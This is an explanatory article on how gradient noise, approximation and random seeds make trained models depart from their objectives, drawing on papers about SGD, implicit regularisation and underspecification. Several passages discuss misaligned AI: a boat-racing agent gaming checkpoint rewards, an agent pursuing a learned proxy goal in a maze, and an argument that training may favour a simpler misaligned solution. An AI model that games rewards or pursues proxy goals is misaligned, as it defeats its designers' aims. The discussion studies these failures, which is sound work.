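# How randomness and approximation in machine learning make systems depart from their objectives

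## The steps between an objective and a system's behaviour

In machine learning, a computer adjusts a large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, until the program that uses them does well on examples. The designers write an objective rather than the program's rules. The objective is a function that scores every setting of the parameters, and training is meant to minimize or maximize that score. In probabilistic work, the designers instead specify a probability distribution, called the target distribution, and look for a procedure whose outputs follow it.

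Finding the exact minimum of a realistic objective usually takes more computation than is feasible, and so does computing most distributions exactly. Computers therefore run procedures that need less computation, many of which make random choices, and the result departs from what the designers specified. Often the departure is only a small loss of accuracy. In other cases the procedure favours outcomes that nobody specified, or two runs of the same program produce models that behave differently.

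### One system, from aim to output

The language model Olmo 3 is a convenient example because its developer, the Allen Institute for AI, published the data, the code and the intermediate versions of the model. The paper *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) lists the abilities the developers wanted it to have: reasoning over long documents, coding, following instructions, general chat, recalling facts and calling other software. A computer cannot minimise "general chat", so somebody has to turn these aims into an objective, which is a function that a computer can minimise.

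In the first and longest stage of training, designers usually train the model to predict the next token in a text, where tokens are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, the model computes next-token probabilities, which are the probabilities of each token in its vocabulary coming next. The loss, or penalty, for a single prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that did come next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.61. The objective is the average loss over all the text the designers care about.

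Nobody has all the text that could be used for training, so the average loss over a sample (the empirical risk) stands in for the average over everything (the population risk). Ettinger and colleagues, for example, assembled a mix of 5.9 trillion tokens from web pages, academic PDFs, code and other sources. If the average loss is all that matters, the choice of sample may make very little difference. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) reports training a model of 1.5 billion parameters on each of three separately drawn pools of a billion tokens. With the best of the settings tried, the loss on fresh text was 2.977, 2.977 and 2.976, and over four settings the standard deviation between pools ranged from 0.0002 to 0.003. However, all three models had only a billion distinct tokens to learn from, and the comparison can't detect any harm this did to all of them equally.

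Next comes the training procedure. The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one per parameter, each giving the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter increases. Gradient descent computes the list, moves every parameter a small step downhill and repeats:

w ← w − η · (gradient of the average loss at w)

where w stands for the weights and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. An exact gradient takes a pass over the entire dataset. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo, one exact step would have meant processing 5.9 trillion tokens, which is more than the 5.5 trillion that the whole first stage got through in about 45 days on 512 and later 1,024 graphics processors. So the engineers used minibatches. Each update relied on a batch of 8 million tokens, and the run made somewhere between 650,000 and 700,000 updates. This is stochastic gradient descent, the method from which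 most present-day training algorithms descend. The difference between the slope on a batch and the slope on all the data is the gradient noise.

Training involves chance in the choice of batches and in the starting weights, which are normally random numbers. *Intelligence plays dice* (Sabuncu, 2020) lists other sources, including random rotations of training images and dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units of the network during training. A pseudo-random number generator produces these choices from a starting number, the seed. They are therefore not truly random, as radioactive decay is, and a programmer who fixes the seed can in principle repeat them all.

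In the second stage of training, on 100 billion tokens of selected material, the Olmo engineers trained the 32-billion-parameter model twice, with different random seeds for the order of the data, and averaged the two sets of weights. After that, the objective changed several times. The version of Olmo that reasons step by step was trained on example answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and then through reinforcement learning, which raises the probability of outputs that earn a reward. Ettinger and colleagues write that theory gives little guidance at this point, so they tried several learning rates at each stage and kept the run that scored best.

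A trained language model produces probabilities for the next token, and a separate procedure, called decoding, turns them into text. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes decoding in the company's Claude models. The software discards the least likely tokens, keeping enough of the others to cover 99 or 99.9 per cent of the probability, and draws one of those at random. The same model can therefore give different answers to the same question even when its weights haven't changed.

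### Why designers settle for less than the exact answer

Inexact training saves computation, but there is also a statistical argument for it. Bottou and Bousquet point out in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning* that the empirical risk only approximates what the designer cares about. If it differs from the population risk in the second decimal place, minimising it to the ninth is wasted effort. The time saved by stopping earlier can go into processing more examples.

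The work each method needs can be calculated for a simple class of models whose loss has a single valley. Let n be the number of examples, d the number of parameters, and ρ the tolerated gap between the average training loss reached and its minimum. Full gradient descent needs work proportional to n·d·κ·log(1/ρ), where κ measures how stretched the valley is. Stochastic gradient descent with one example at a time needs work proportional to d·ν·κ²/ρ, where ν depends on the noise, so its work does not grow with the number of examples.

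With a million examples, κ = 10, ν = 1 and the remaining constants ignored, full gradient descent takes about 69 million units of work per parameter to reach a tolerance of one in a thousand, while the stochastic method takes 100,000. For a tolerance of one in a billion, full gradient descent takes about 207 million and the stochastic method 100 billion. In their comparison, the stochastic methods optimise worst but learn best when computing time is limited. The calculation assumes a loss with a single valley, which neural networks do not have, so it illustrates the reasoning but does not prove anything about Olmo. Sabuncu agrees that researchers first adopted randomness to save computation, but holds that they now value it because it tends to make models more robust on new data.

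Approximation is also used when the target is a probability distribution. Suppose a diagnostic program has to judge which of 100 conditions a patient has, each one present or absent. Bayes' rule combines the prior probability of every combination of conditions with the probability of the test results under that combination. This gives the posterior, the distribution over the unknowns given the data. To make the probabilities add up to one, the program must divide by a sum over all 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10³⁰. Approximate inference is any tractable procedure that replaces such a calculation.

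One substitute that takes little computation is to report only the mode, the single most probable outcome, but this can be a poor summary. If a coin that lands heads 60 per cent of the time is tossed 100 times, the most probable sequence is 100 heads in a row. That sequence would turn up about once in 10²² attempts, while nearly every sequence anyone would observe has between 45 and 75 heads.

Another substitute is a simpler distribution that lies close to the posterior, and then "close" needs a definition. The usual one is the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence:

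KL(p, q) = Σ p(x) · log( p(x) / q(x) )

KL(p, q) is zero when p and q are identical and positive otherwise, but it is not a distance in the everyday sense, because the order matters. Let p give two outcomes the probabilities (0.5, 0.5) and let q give them (0.9, 0.1). With natural logarithms, KL(p, q) = 0.5·log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5·log(0.5/0.1) = 0.51, and KL(q, p) = 0.9·log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1·log(0.1/0.5) = 0.37. The terms are weighted by the probabilities of the first distribution, so KL(p, q) is large when p gives substantial probability to an outcome that q nearly rules out. If q were (1, 0), KL(p, q) would be infinite and KL(q, p) would be 0.69. A programmer who searches for the best simple distribution will generally find a different one depending on whether it comes first or second.

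The next-token training loss also includes a KL divergence. On average, the loss equals KL(text, model) plus a constant that depends only on the text. Because the text is the first argument, the loss penalises a model most heavily for giving almost no probability to things people do write.

### Splitting the error into parts

Statisticians have a standard way to account for how far a trained model falls short of the best possible one. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, restate it from Bottou and Bousquet. Write L for the population risk, and consider four functions:

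- f\*, the best function of any kind;
- f_F, the best that the chosen architecture can express;
- f_n, the one within that architecture with the lowest average loss on the sample;
- f̂, the one that training returned.

Then

L(f̂) − L(f\*) = [L(f_F) − L(f\*)] + [L(f_n) − L(f_F)] + [L(f̂) − L(f_n)]

The three bracketed terms are, in order, the approximation error, the estimation error and the optimisation error. A bigger network reduces the approximation error, and more data reduces the estimation error. The optimisation error depends on the training procedure and when it stops. Real projects do stop training while the model can still improve. For example, Ettinger and colleagues released one version of their reasoning model, continued the reinforcement learning for another 21 days, and got a better one.

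Maier and colleagues use the formula to define the "objective satisfaction assumption", the common belief that a trained model minimises its objective. Formally, the assumption is that no function has a lower L than f̂. This standard is so strict that a model whose risk is one part in a million above the minimum fails it, just as a useless model does. They base an argument about loss of control over AI systems on the failure of the assumption, but knowing that it fails is not enough to tell how large the departure is or what form it takes.

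Maier and colleagues also make a slip in their algebra when they state that none of the three terms can be negative. The optimisation error can be, because training minimises the average loss on the sample, whereas that term measures a difference in population risk. Suppose the population risks of f\*, f_F and f_n are 1.00, 1.10 and 1.40, the last being high because f_n has fitted accidents of the sample. An engineer who stops training early might end with a model at 1.25, which is better than f_n. The approximation error is then 0.10, the estimation error 0.30 and the optimisation error −0.15. Since a negative term could in principle cancel a positive one, a single nonzero term is not enough to refute the objective satisfaction assumption, contrary to their claim. An exact cancellation would be very unlikely in practice, so their conclusion that trained models almost never satisfy the assumption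 still holds.

Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Analysis of Deep Learning*, measure the optimisation error on the sample, where it cannot be negative. This turns the equation for the total error into an inequality. The expected total is at most the approximation error, plus the expected optimisation error, plus twice the expected value of the largest gap between sample average and population average for any model in the class. Two of the three approaches they review leave out optimisation error by assuming that training finds the exact minimum on the sample. The third analyses the training algorithm, but its guarantees are for a special architecture of many small networks side by side.

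However the error is broken down, the total is a single number, the average loss above the minimum. Two models can have the same total even if they fail on entirely different inputs. *Trajectory Soup* (2026) reports a mild example, in which two branches of one language-model training run differed only in the seed that shuffled the data. Their overall benchmark averages were 49.49 and 49.55, but one was better at general and professional knowledge and the other at mathematics and code.

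### Systematic shift and run-to-run spread

The two kinds of departure that matter most below can produce the same average squared error. In a small example, the right answer to a question is 10. System A always outputs 12, while System B outputs 8 or 12 with equal probability. Both are off by 2 every time, so both have an average squared error of 4.

The standard decomposition of squared error pulls them apart:

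average squared error = (average output − right answer)² + variance of the output

Bias is the difference between the average output and the right answer. System A has a bias of 2 and no variance, so its mean squared error is 2² + 0 = 4. System B's average output is 10, the right answer, so it has no bias, but its variance is 4 and its mean squared error is therefore also 4. Averaging many outputs reduces B's error but not A's. The mean of 100 outputs from B will usually be within 0.4 of the right answer, while the mean of 100 outputs from A is still 12. However, a single output from B is always off by 2, and many outputs, such as an essay or the deletion of a file, can't be averaged.

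System A illustrates systematic shift, a departure from the objective or target distribution that recurs in every run because of how the procedure works. System B illustrates run-to-run spread, the differences in outcome between runs that share the same objective, data and settings. Real systems have both. For example, if the target is 10, a system that outputs 11 or 13 with equal chance has a bias of 2 and a variance of 1.

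Whether an error counts as spread or as a constant error depends on which runs are included. Suppose the correct output is 10, and a laboratory trains two models that differ only in the seed. One always outputs 8 and the other always outputs 12. The laboratory sees spread across the two models, but a customer who has bought only the second gets a constant error of 2 and can't detect or correct it by asking the model again.

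Shift can come from randomness as well as from approximation. Random errors that cancel on average can still shift the average result if the calculation that follows them is nonlinear. Suppose noise of +1 or −1, with equal chance, is added to 3 and the result is squared. The outcome is 16 or 4, which gives an average of 10, while the square of 3 is 9. Averaging over more repetitions does not remove this difference.

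Spread is easier to observe than shift, because it takes only repeated runs. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports results for the 7-billion-parameter reasoning version of Olmo 3 after further training with three different seeds and otherwise identical settings. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the three models scored 67.9, 70.0 and 70.8 per cent. With 30 questions in a year's competition, the widest gap is less than one question. The seed that scored highest on the 2024 test also scored highest on the 2025 test but lowest on the 2026 test, so there is little reason to call it the better seed. Three runs give only a rough estimate of the spread, and they don't measure shift. If shortcuts in the training method had lowered all three scores by five points, the spread would be the same. Detecting a shift requires a comparison,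 such as with the exact answer on a problem small enough to solve, or with a procedure that takes more computation but whose error is known to be smaller.

### Wrong objectives and programming bugs

Two other kinds of failure can look the same from outside. The first is an objective that does not express the aim. Maier and colleagues describe an agent that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners and circled endlessly to collect checkpoint rewards without finishing the race. Training had worked in that the agent earned a high score. The fault lay in the scoring rule, so an exact optimiser would not have removed it.

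*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) coined the terms "outer alignment" and "inner alignment". Outer alignment is agreement between the designers' aim and the objective they wrote. Some trained models may pursue a goal of their own by internal search, and inner alignment is agreement between that goal and the written objective. In the paper's example, an agent is rewarded for reaching a door, and all the doors in its training mazes are red. Reaching a door and reaching something red therefore earn the same reward during training. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, the agent may head for either.

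The objective in the maze is correct, but the training data don't determine which sort of agent emerges, because either sort could minimise the training loss perfectly. The result then depends on the architecture and on details of the training procedure, possibly including its random choices. The maze is therefore partly an example of the effects of approximation and chance, unlike the boat race.

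Bugs should also be kept separate from approximations, which engineers accept deliberately. An episode at Anthropic in 2025 involved both in the same line of code. To choose a token, the software must first find the most probable candidates, and an exact search used to be slow because the calculation was divided among many chips. For speed, Anthropic used an approximate search, accepting that it could make mistakes among the least probable tokens, where they hardly matter. A fault in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip, then caused the search to return badly wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations, sometimes leaving out the most probable token.

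Whether a departure is an approximation or a bug depends on what the engineers intended, and the outputs alone may not show which it is. Early complaints from users were hard to distinguish from ordinary variation in feedback, and the same prompt could succeed on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic eventually switched to an exact search after finding that it no longer slowed the system as it once had. The company said the correct version might slightly change which tokens near the cut-off can be sampled.

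## How gradient noise changes what training minimises

Gradient noise can shift the weights systematically away from the path of exact gradient descent, even though the slope of the loss on a random batch equals, on average, the slope on all the data. If steps were infinitely small, the noise would only scatter the weights around that path from run to run. With steps of ordinary size, the slope on each batch depends on where earlier batches have moved the weights, and these effects need not cancel.

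Suppose a model has a single weight w and its training data is split into two batches. The loss is 1.5(w − 1)² on the first batch and 0.5(w + 1)² on the second, so the average loss is lowest at w = 0.5. With a learning rate of 0.1, a step on the first batch turns w into 0.7w + 0.3, and a step on the second turns it into 0.9w − 0.1. If a program goes through both batches repeatedly, in a fresh random order each time, w settles at 0.541 on average over the shuffles, rather than 0.5. It also varies between passes, because a pass that ends on the first batch leaves w 0.06 higher than one that ends on the second. With a learning rate of 0.01, the average is 0.504. Exact gradient descent reaches 0.5 at either rate.

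### The modified loss

Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021), in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, calculated this shift for models in general. They used backward error analysis, a method from the numerical solution of differential equations, to find a second loss. Smooth descent on this second loss passes through the points that the real procedure reaches in discrete steps.

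Write C(w) for the average loss on the training data, ∇C for its gradient and H for its matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the slope changes from place to place. A weight vector that slides smoothly down C for a time η arrives at

w − η∇C + (η²/2)·H∇C

if terms in η³ and beyond are small enough to ignore. The last term is there because the slope changes on the way. A single step of gradient descent uses only the slope at the starting point, so it lacks that term. Smooth descent on C + (η/4)‖∇C‖², where ‖∇C‖ is the length of the gradient, makes up the difference exactly at this order.

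Now divide the data into m batches with losses C₁ to C_m and take one step on each, which makes one epoch, or pass through the data. The slope on batch j reflects the moves made on every earlier batch k, and each such pair adds a term η²·H_j∇C_k. Average over all the orders in which the batches could come. Batch k comes before batch j in half of them, so the pairs of different batches contribute half their total. Smooth descent on C for the same length of time contains half the total over all pairs, including each batch paired with itself. The difference is therefore the self-pairs, and the loss that accounts for it is

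C(w) + (η/4m) · Σ ‖∇C_k(w)‖²

with the sum running over the m batches. The second term is an implicit regulariser, an extra penalty that training acts on although nobody wrote it into the objective. In the example with one weight, this formula puts the minimum at 0.533 for a learning rate of 0.1 and at 0.504 for 0.01, close to the true averages.

The penalty splits into two parts:

(η/4)·‖∇C‖² + (η/4m) · Σ ‖∇C_k − ∇C‖²

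The first part depends on the full gradient and also applies to exact gradient descent. It is zero at every minimum of C, so it can change the path training takes but doesn't move the minima. The second part measures how much the batch gradients differ. At w = 0.5 in the example, the two batches have slopes of −1.5 and 1.5, which cancel in the full gradient but have a variance of 2.25. The penalty is lower a little to the right, where one batch's slope has shrunk by more than the other's has grown.

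Disagreement also depends on batch size. For batches of B examples from a much larger dataset, the second part averages (η/4B)·Γ(w), where Γ is the mean squared distance between the gradient on one example and the gradient on all of them. Doubling both the learning rate and the batch size leaves this average unchanged. Practitioners already knew a similar rule, and Smith and colleagues confirmed that test accuracy stayed about the same when they held the ratio of learning rate to batch size, η/B, constant, provided the batches were not too large.

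The result describes the mean over shuffles, not any single run, and covers one epoch in which the program uses every example exactly once. If the program drew batches at random with repeats, self-pairs would occur by chance and the disagreement part would vanish at this order of approximation. In the example, w would then average exactly 0.5.

The learning rate must also be small enough for terms in (mη)³ to be negligible, which is a severe restriction. Smith and colleagues tested the theory on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, with 50,000 training images and batches of 32. That makes m about 1,560, so at their best learning rate, 1/64, mη is about 24.

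The formula did better in the experiments than one would expect from that number. Smith and colleagues trained an image network for 6,400 epochs at a learning rate of 1/512, which is too low for the best test accuracy, and added the penalty to the loss explicitly, with an adjustable strength in place of η. The penalty raised test accuracy, and its best strength was 1/64, the same as the best learning rate without it. Without the penalty, the learning rate that gave the best test accuracy was 16 times the one that gave the best training accuracy, but the two rates were equal when the penalty was included.

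*Implicit regularisation in stochastic gradient descent* (Rosca and Deisenroth, 2023) derives a variant without the averaging, which gives a modified loss for the exact sequence of batches used. Its extra term lowers the modified loss at weights where the gradient on the current batch points the same way as the gradients on earlier batches. The order of the data normally depends on the seed, so this is one way two seeds can give different models. Rosca and Deisenroth left experimental tests to later work, and their formula also requires small steps.

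### Drift along a valley of perfect fits

Large networks can often fit every training example exactly. With squared error, the gradient of every batch is then zero, so the gradient noise disappears and the modified loss has the same lowest points as the original. Noise in the labels doesn't disappear, and its effect can be calculated exactly in a model with two weights.

The model outputs w₁w₂ and should output 1, so the loss is ½(w₁w₂ − 1)². Every pair with product 1 has zero loss, including (2, 0.5) and (1, 1), and exact gradient descent that starts at such a pair stays there. Now let the program replace the label at each step with 1.5 or 0.5, chosen at random. If e is the output minus the noisy label, one step is

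w₁ ← w₁ − ηe·w₂ and w₂ ← w₂ − ηe·w₁

Squaring both new weights and subtracting makes the cross terms cancel:

new (w₁² − w₂²) = (1 − η²e²) · old (w₁² − w₂²)

Only the square of e appears, so the sign of the noise doesn't matter. As long as ηe stays between −1 and 1, every step with a nonzero e shrinks the difference between the squares of the two weights, whatever the sequence of labels. A single step can still move the weights further apart, but their product stays near 1, so they are close in size once the difference of squares is small. From (2, 0.5), with a learning rate of 0.1 and residuals of about 0.5, each step multiplies the difference of squares by 0.9975. After 1,000 steps it has fallen from 3.75 to about 0.31, and the weights are near (1.08, 0.93), approaching (1, 1). Noise that averages zero has therefore moved the weights systematically between solutions that have the same loss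 under the clean objective.

The general version is a theorem in Blanc, Gupta and colleagues (2020), *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process*. Let h(x, w) be the model's output on input x. Training on squared error with fresh label noise at each step can settle at a perfect fit only where the quantity

(1/n) · Σ ‖∇h(x_i, w)‖²

is at a local minimum among perfect fits. It measures how strongly the outputs react to small changes in the weights. For the model with two weights it is w₁² + w₂², which equals 4.25 at (2, 0.5) and 2 at (1, 1).

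The move does not change that small model's output, which is 1 in both places. But larger networks that fit the training data perfectly can differ on new inputs. Blanc and colleagues trained a two-layer network to learn a curve through 12 points in a plane. Without label noise, five random starts led to noticeably different curves, all with zero training error. Label noise reduced this variation, and ten random starts led to simple curves that ran nearly straight between the points.

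In a second experiment, the task was to recover a 100 × 100 matrix of rank 5 from 2,500 measurements. Training error reached zero with and without label noise, but test error reached zero only in the runs with noise.

Training with label noise is equivalent to ordinary training on a dataset that contains each input twice, once with its label too high and once with its label too low, so no model can fit both copies. Blanc and colleagues suggest that real data that are hard to fit may have a similar effect, but they did not prove it.

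*What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?* (Li, Wang and Arora, 2021) helps explain why the drift takes so long. It describes the perfect fits as the floor of a valley. Noise shakes the weights quickly across the valley, and the walls push them back. Because the walls are steeper in some places than in others, these pushes don't quite cancel along the floor, and the weights move slowly towards places where the walls are less steep. The movement per step is proportional to the square of the learning rate η, so a noticeable change takes about 1/η² steps, or 10,000 when η is 0.01.

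The form of the noise also affects how the parameters move. In the limit of small learning rates, label noise produces a deterministic drift towards minima with lower total curvature. Noise of equal strength in every direction produces a drift towards minima that are flatter by a different measure, and also makes the parameters wander randomly among the minima.

Li and colleagues also quantified the benefit of the drift for one model. The task is to learn a linear rule that uses only κ of d possible inputs. Training with label noise needs a number of examples proportional to κ·log(d), whereas gradient descent from very large starting weights needs a number proportional to d. With 10,000 inputs and 1,000 examples, the average error of gradient descent from those weights is at least 90 per cent of the error from always predicting zero. The comparison somewhat favours noise, since earlier work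 had shown that gradient descent from small starting weights also finds sparse rules.

### Sampling from a posterior, or going round in circles

With a constant learning rate and noise that never dies out, the weights never stop moving. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (Mandt, Hoffman and Blei, 2017) proposes that their long-run distribution near a minimum is bell-shaped, and that a suitable learning rate makes it resemble the Bayesian posterior.

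Suppose a model has one weight, the loss is the negative log-probability of an example, its curvature at the minimum is a, and the prior has little influence. After N examples, the posterior is roughly a bell curve with variance 1/(Na). Stochastic gradient descent with learning rate η and batch size B gives a bell curve with variance of about ηs²/(2aB), where s² is the variance of the gradient between examples. The two variances are equal if η = 2B/(Ns²), which is 0.02 for 10,000 examples, batches of 100 and s² = 1.

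With many weights, the same learning rate applies in every direction. If the curvature is 100 in one direction and 1 in another, the posterior variance is 100 times larger in the second. But when the noise is proportional to the curvature, as with label noise, the analysis by Li and colleagues gives a cloud of equal width in both directions. Mandt and colleagues therefore choose the learning rate that minimises the KL divergence between the cloud and the posterior. The minimum is generally not zero.

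In *Stochastic gradient descent performs variational inference, converges to limit cycles for deep networks* (2018), Chaudhari and Soatto argued that the long-run distribution of the weights favours low values of some function other than the loss, unless the noise is equally strong in all directions. They also argued that the weights tend to travel in loops. This can happen with only two weights. Suppose the noise tends to push both weights up together or down together, in a valley three times as steep for the second weight as for the first. After an upward push, the second weight returns quickly and the first slowly, so the weights return by a different path. A downward push produces another loop in the same direction. On average the weights circle the minimum, which the gradient of the loss alone would never make them do. Engineers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of training,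 which shrinks such loops.

Both accounts treat training as a continuous random process and usually assume that each batch is drawn afresh at random. Smith and colleagues object that in practice the program uses each example once per epoch, which cancels the noise over an epoch to first order in the learning rate. To separate the random-process and finite-step explanations, they replaced the single step on each batch with n steps at a learning rate of η/n. To first order this leaves the noise unchanged, so the random-process account predicts similar test accuracy, but it makes the finite-step penalty n times weaker. On CIFAR-10 the best accuracy fell from 93.5 per cent with one step per batch to 88.8 per cent with 16, which fits the finite-step explanation much better.

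The link to the posterior also matters for an argument about AI alignment. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland et al., 2025) considers a simple solution that fits the data slightly worse but is misaligned, and a complex one that fits better and does what the designers intended. In Bayesian theory, the posterior gives more probability to the region with the lower value of n·ℓ + λ·log(n), where n is the number of examples, ℓ the average loss and λ a measure of complexity. If the simple solution has ℓ = 0.51 and λ = 10, and the complex one has ℓ = 0.50 and λ = 50, the simple one is more probable until there are about 43,000 examples.

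Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues present the inference from the posterior to gradient descent as a hypothesis, and note that training doesn't necessarily find the most probable weights. There is reason to doubt the inference when the two solutions lie in separate valleys. The posterior assigns each valley a probability, but Li and colleagues cite a result that the number of steps needed to jump between valleys grows exponentially in 1/η. At small learning rates, where a run ends up may depend far more on its early steps than on the valleys' posterior probabilities.

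### Whether training needs the noise

If small batches help because their noise acts as a penalty, replacing the noise with an explicit penalty should give the same benefit. Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) tested this on CIFAR-10 in *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization* by computing every gradient on all 50,000 images. Plain full-batch training did poorly. With more steps, a strict cap on the size of each update and an explicit penalty on gradient size, a standard network reached 95.68 per cent accuracy, about as good as a well-tuned run with small batches. That run still altered the images at random, but a version with no randomness in its gradients also passed 95 per cent. It took far more computation than ordinary training. The result refutes the claim that good performance requires gradient noise, but the noise may still have an effect, since Geiping and colleagues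 had to make these other changes to match small-batch training.

In *Disentangling the Mechanisms Behind Implicit Regularization in SGD*, Novack, Kaur and colleagues (2022) tested which penalty could account for the difference in test accuracy between small-batch and large-batch training. They compared batches of 128 images with batches of 5,120 on four image-recognition tasks, then tried to close the gap by adding penalties to the large-batch runs. One was the squared gradient norm, calculated on groups of 128 images within each large batch. A second, the Fisher penalty, was the same except that it used labels drawn from the model's own predictions. A third, the Jacobian penalty, measured how strongly the outputs change with the weights, regardless of whether the outputs are right. The figures are test accuracies in per cent, averaged over two or three starts.

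| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small batches | 92.33 | 71.01 | 39.64 | 93.69 |
| Large batches | 90.00 | 66.45 | 27.71 | 90.37 |
| Large, gradient penalty | 91.98 | 70.22 | 37.78 | 92.77 |
| Large, Fisher penalty | 91.79 | 71.19 | 40.25 | 93.72 |
| Large, average Jacobian penalty | 90.41 | 65.95 | 22.86 | 91.76 |

The gradient and Fisher penalties recover most or all of the lost accuracy. But when Novack and colleagues calculated the gradient penalty on groups of 2,560 images, accuracy on CIFAR-100 dropped to 64.23 per cent, worse than with no penalty. This is consistent with the split above, because in large groups the disagreement mostly averages out and little more than the full-gradient part remains. The disagreement therefore seems to be the useful part.

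The failure of the Jacobian penalty is a reason not to assume that the label-noise theory applies to ordinary image training, because that theory also predicts a penalty on how sensitive outputs are to changes in the weights. But the two penalties match only loosely, because Novack and colleagues averaged the sensitivities over a group of images before squaring them, while the theorem squares them for each example separately.

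They also found that results on CIFAR-10 often don't hold on other datasets. Rescaling each large-batch update to the length of a small-batch one nearly matched small-batch accuracy on CIFAR-10 (92.16 against 92.33 per cent), but fell well short on CIFAR-100 (68.4 against 71.21). Adding artificial noise, which others had reported to work on CIFAR-10, reached at most 67.54 per cent on CIFAR-100. Most of the evidence from Smith and colleagues, and from Geiping and colleagues, is on CIFAR-10.

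Gradient descent can also drift without noise if its steps are large. When the curvature exceeds 2/η, each step overshoots the bottom of the valley and lands farther from it than it started. This happens in the two-weight model when it trains on the clean label with a learning rate of 0.6, starting at (2, 0.505). The curvature there is about 4.26, above the limit of 3.33, so the output swings above and below 1 by growing amounts. During these swings e isn't zero, so w₁² − w₂² shrinks by the same formula as with noisy labels. After about 20 steps the weights settle near (1.42, 0.70), where the curvature is about 2.5.

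The modified loss does not cover this behaviour, because it is derived for steps well below the limit. *Central flows*, a newer tool, describe the oscillating weights with a smooth path that follows their average over time. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (2024) derives such a path for a given training algorithm, and reports that these paths accurately predict long stretches of real training. Calculating them is feasible only for small networks and datasets. They also become less accurate at high learning rates, and are generally less accurate for the kind of loss that language models use than for squared error.

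### One pass or many

Almost all the evidence that noise helps comes from training that goes over the same examples many times, and even there noise doesn't always help. In *Dissecting the Effects of SGD Noise in Distinct Regimes of Deep Learning*, Sclocchi, Geiger and Wyart (2023) varied the noise level, the number of training images and a scale factor that controls how far the weights must move to fit the data. They trained each network until its loss was exactly zero, so that no run did worse just because it stopped early.

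When the weights barely had to move, a network trained on 1,024 images got worse at telling animals from other objects as the noise increased. With more images, accuracy first fell and then rose. The noise level at which it began to rise was roughly proportional to one over the square root of the number of images, so with 100 times as many images the rise would begin at about a tenth of the noise. When the weights moved far enough to learn new features, the best results came at a noise level not far below the point where training broke down. Sclocchi and colleagues' explanation is that noise enlarges weights that are irrelevant to the task, so the useful weights must grow further to fit the data and training lasts longer, an account that does not rely on flat valleys.

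Language models usually see most of their training text only once, as Olmo 3 did in its first stage. In *Beyond Implicit Bias*, Vyas, Morwani and colleagues (2023) compared training on repeated data with training on fresh data, using the small version of the language model GPT-2 and two image networks. With repeated data, large batches did better at first but then stopped improving, and small batches ended with the lower test loss. With fresh data, large batches were better throughout at an equal number of steps. The remaining advantage of small batches was less computation per step.

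Vyas and colleagues then changed the batch size in the middle of a run. When they increased it, the loss dropped sharply right away and then followed the curve of a run that had used large batches from the start, shifted in time. Switching from large batches to small ones raised the loss immediately. If noise had taken the model into a different region, removing the noise late would not have brought it back. They conclude that noisy training on fresh data follows roughly the same path as exact gradient descent, with some jitter.

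This is compatible with the modified loss. In a single pass over fresh data, each batch is an independent sample of the text the designers care about. If we repeat the derivation with the population risk in place of the average training loss, no self-pairs are missing, the disagreement part disappears, and only the small penalty that exact gradient descent also has remains. On this reading, the disagreement penalty in the first epoch counteracts overfitting that repeated steps on the same sample would cause. The argument is only as accurate as the original derivation, so slower drifts like the one from label noise are still possible.

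Vyas and colleagues found that one regulariser, weight decay, which explicitly penalises large weights, could still improve results in a single pass over fresh data. They also compared the functions that models trained with different amounts of noise compute, since a match in average loss would not by itself show that the models behave alike, and report that these functions are similar. Their results have limits, because one of the image networks made ten passes over altered copies of its images as a stand-in for fresh data, and GPT-2 small is tiny by current standards. When developers run short of text and repeat it, small and large batches can again lead to different models.

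## Why identical training setups produce different models

Two training runs can share their data, architecture and settings, reach the same score on held-out data (examples from the same source as the training data but not used in training), and still produce models that behave differently on other inputs. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training setup underspecified if it can produce many models with about the same held-out score. The objective does not distinguish between these models, so which one training produces depends on choices that nobody makes for their effect on behaviour, such as the random seed.

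D'Amour and colleagues give the example of a standard epidemic model with two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the number of days D for which a person stays infectious. While almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, so early case counts determine only that difference. If it is 0.2 per day, β = 0.3 with D = 10 fits the counts as well as β = 0.7 with D = 2. But with the first pair of values, 30 per cent of the population will have the disease at the peak, and with the second, only 4.5 per cent will. When the researchers fitted this kind of model by gradient descent, they found that the forecast depended on the initial value of D.

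Overfitting is a different problem because an ordinary test on held-out data reveals it. An overfitted model has learned chance patterns in its training sample, so it does worse on data it was not trained on. In the epidemic example, both forecasts would pass a test on held-out counts from the same early weeks, and more counts from those weeks would not help to choose between them.

D'Amour and colleagues also distinguish underspecification from cases in which a shortcut improves the held-out score. They cite a program for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on surgical ink marks around lesions that doctors had judged cancerous. The doctors may have known things that the picture did not show, so a model with the best possible score would use the marks. Every seed should then produce the same fault. If only some seeds produce a fault, the setup can produce a model without it.

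### Equal test scores, different behaviour

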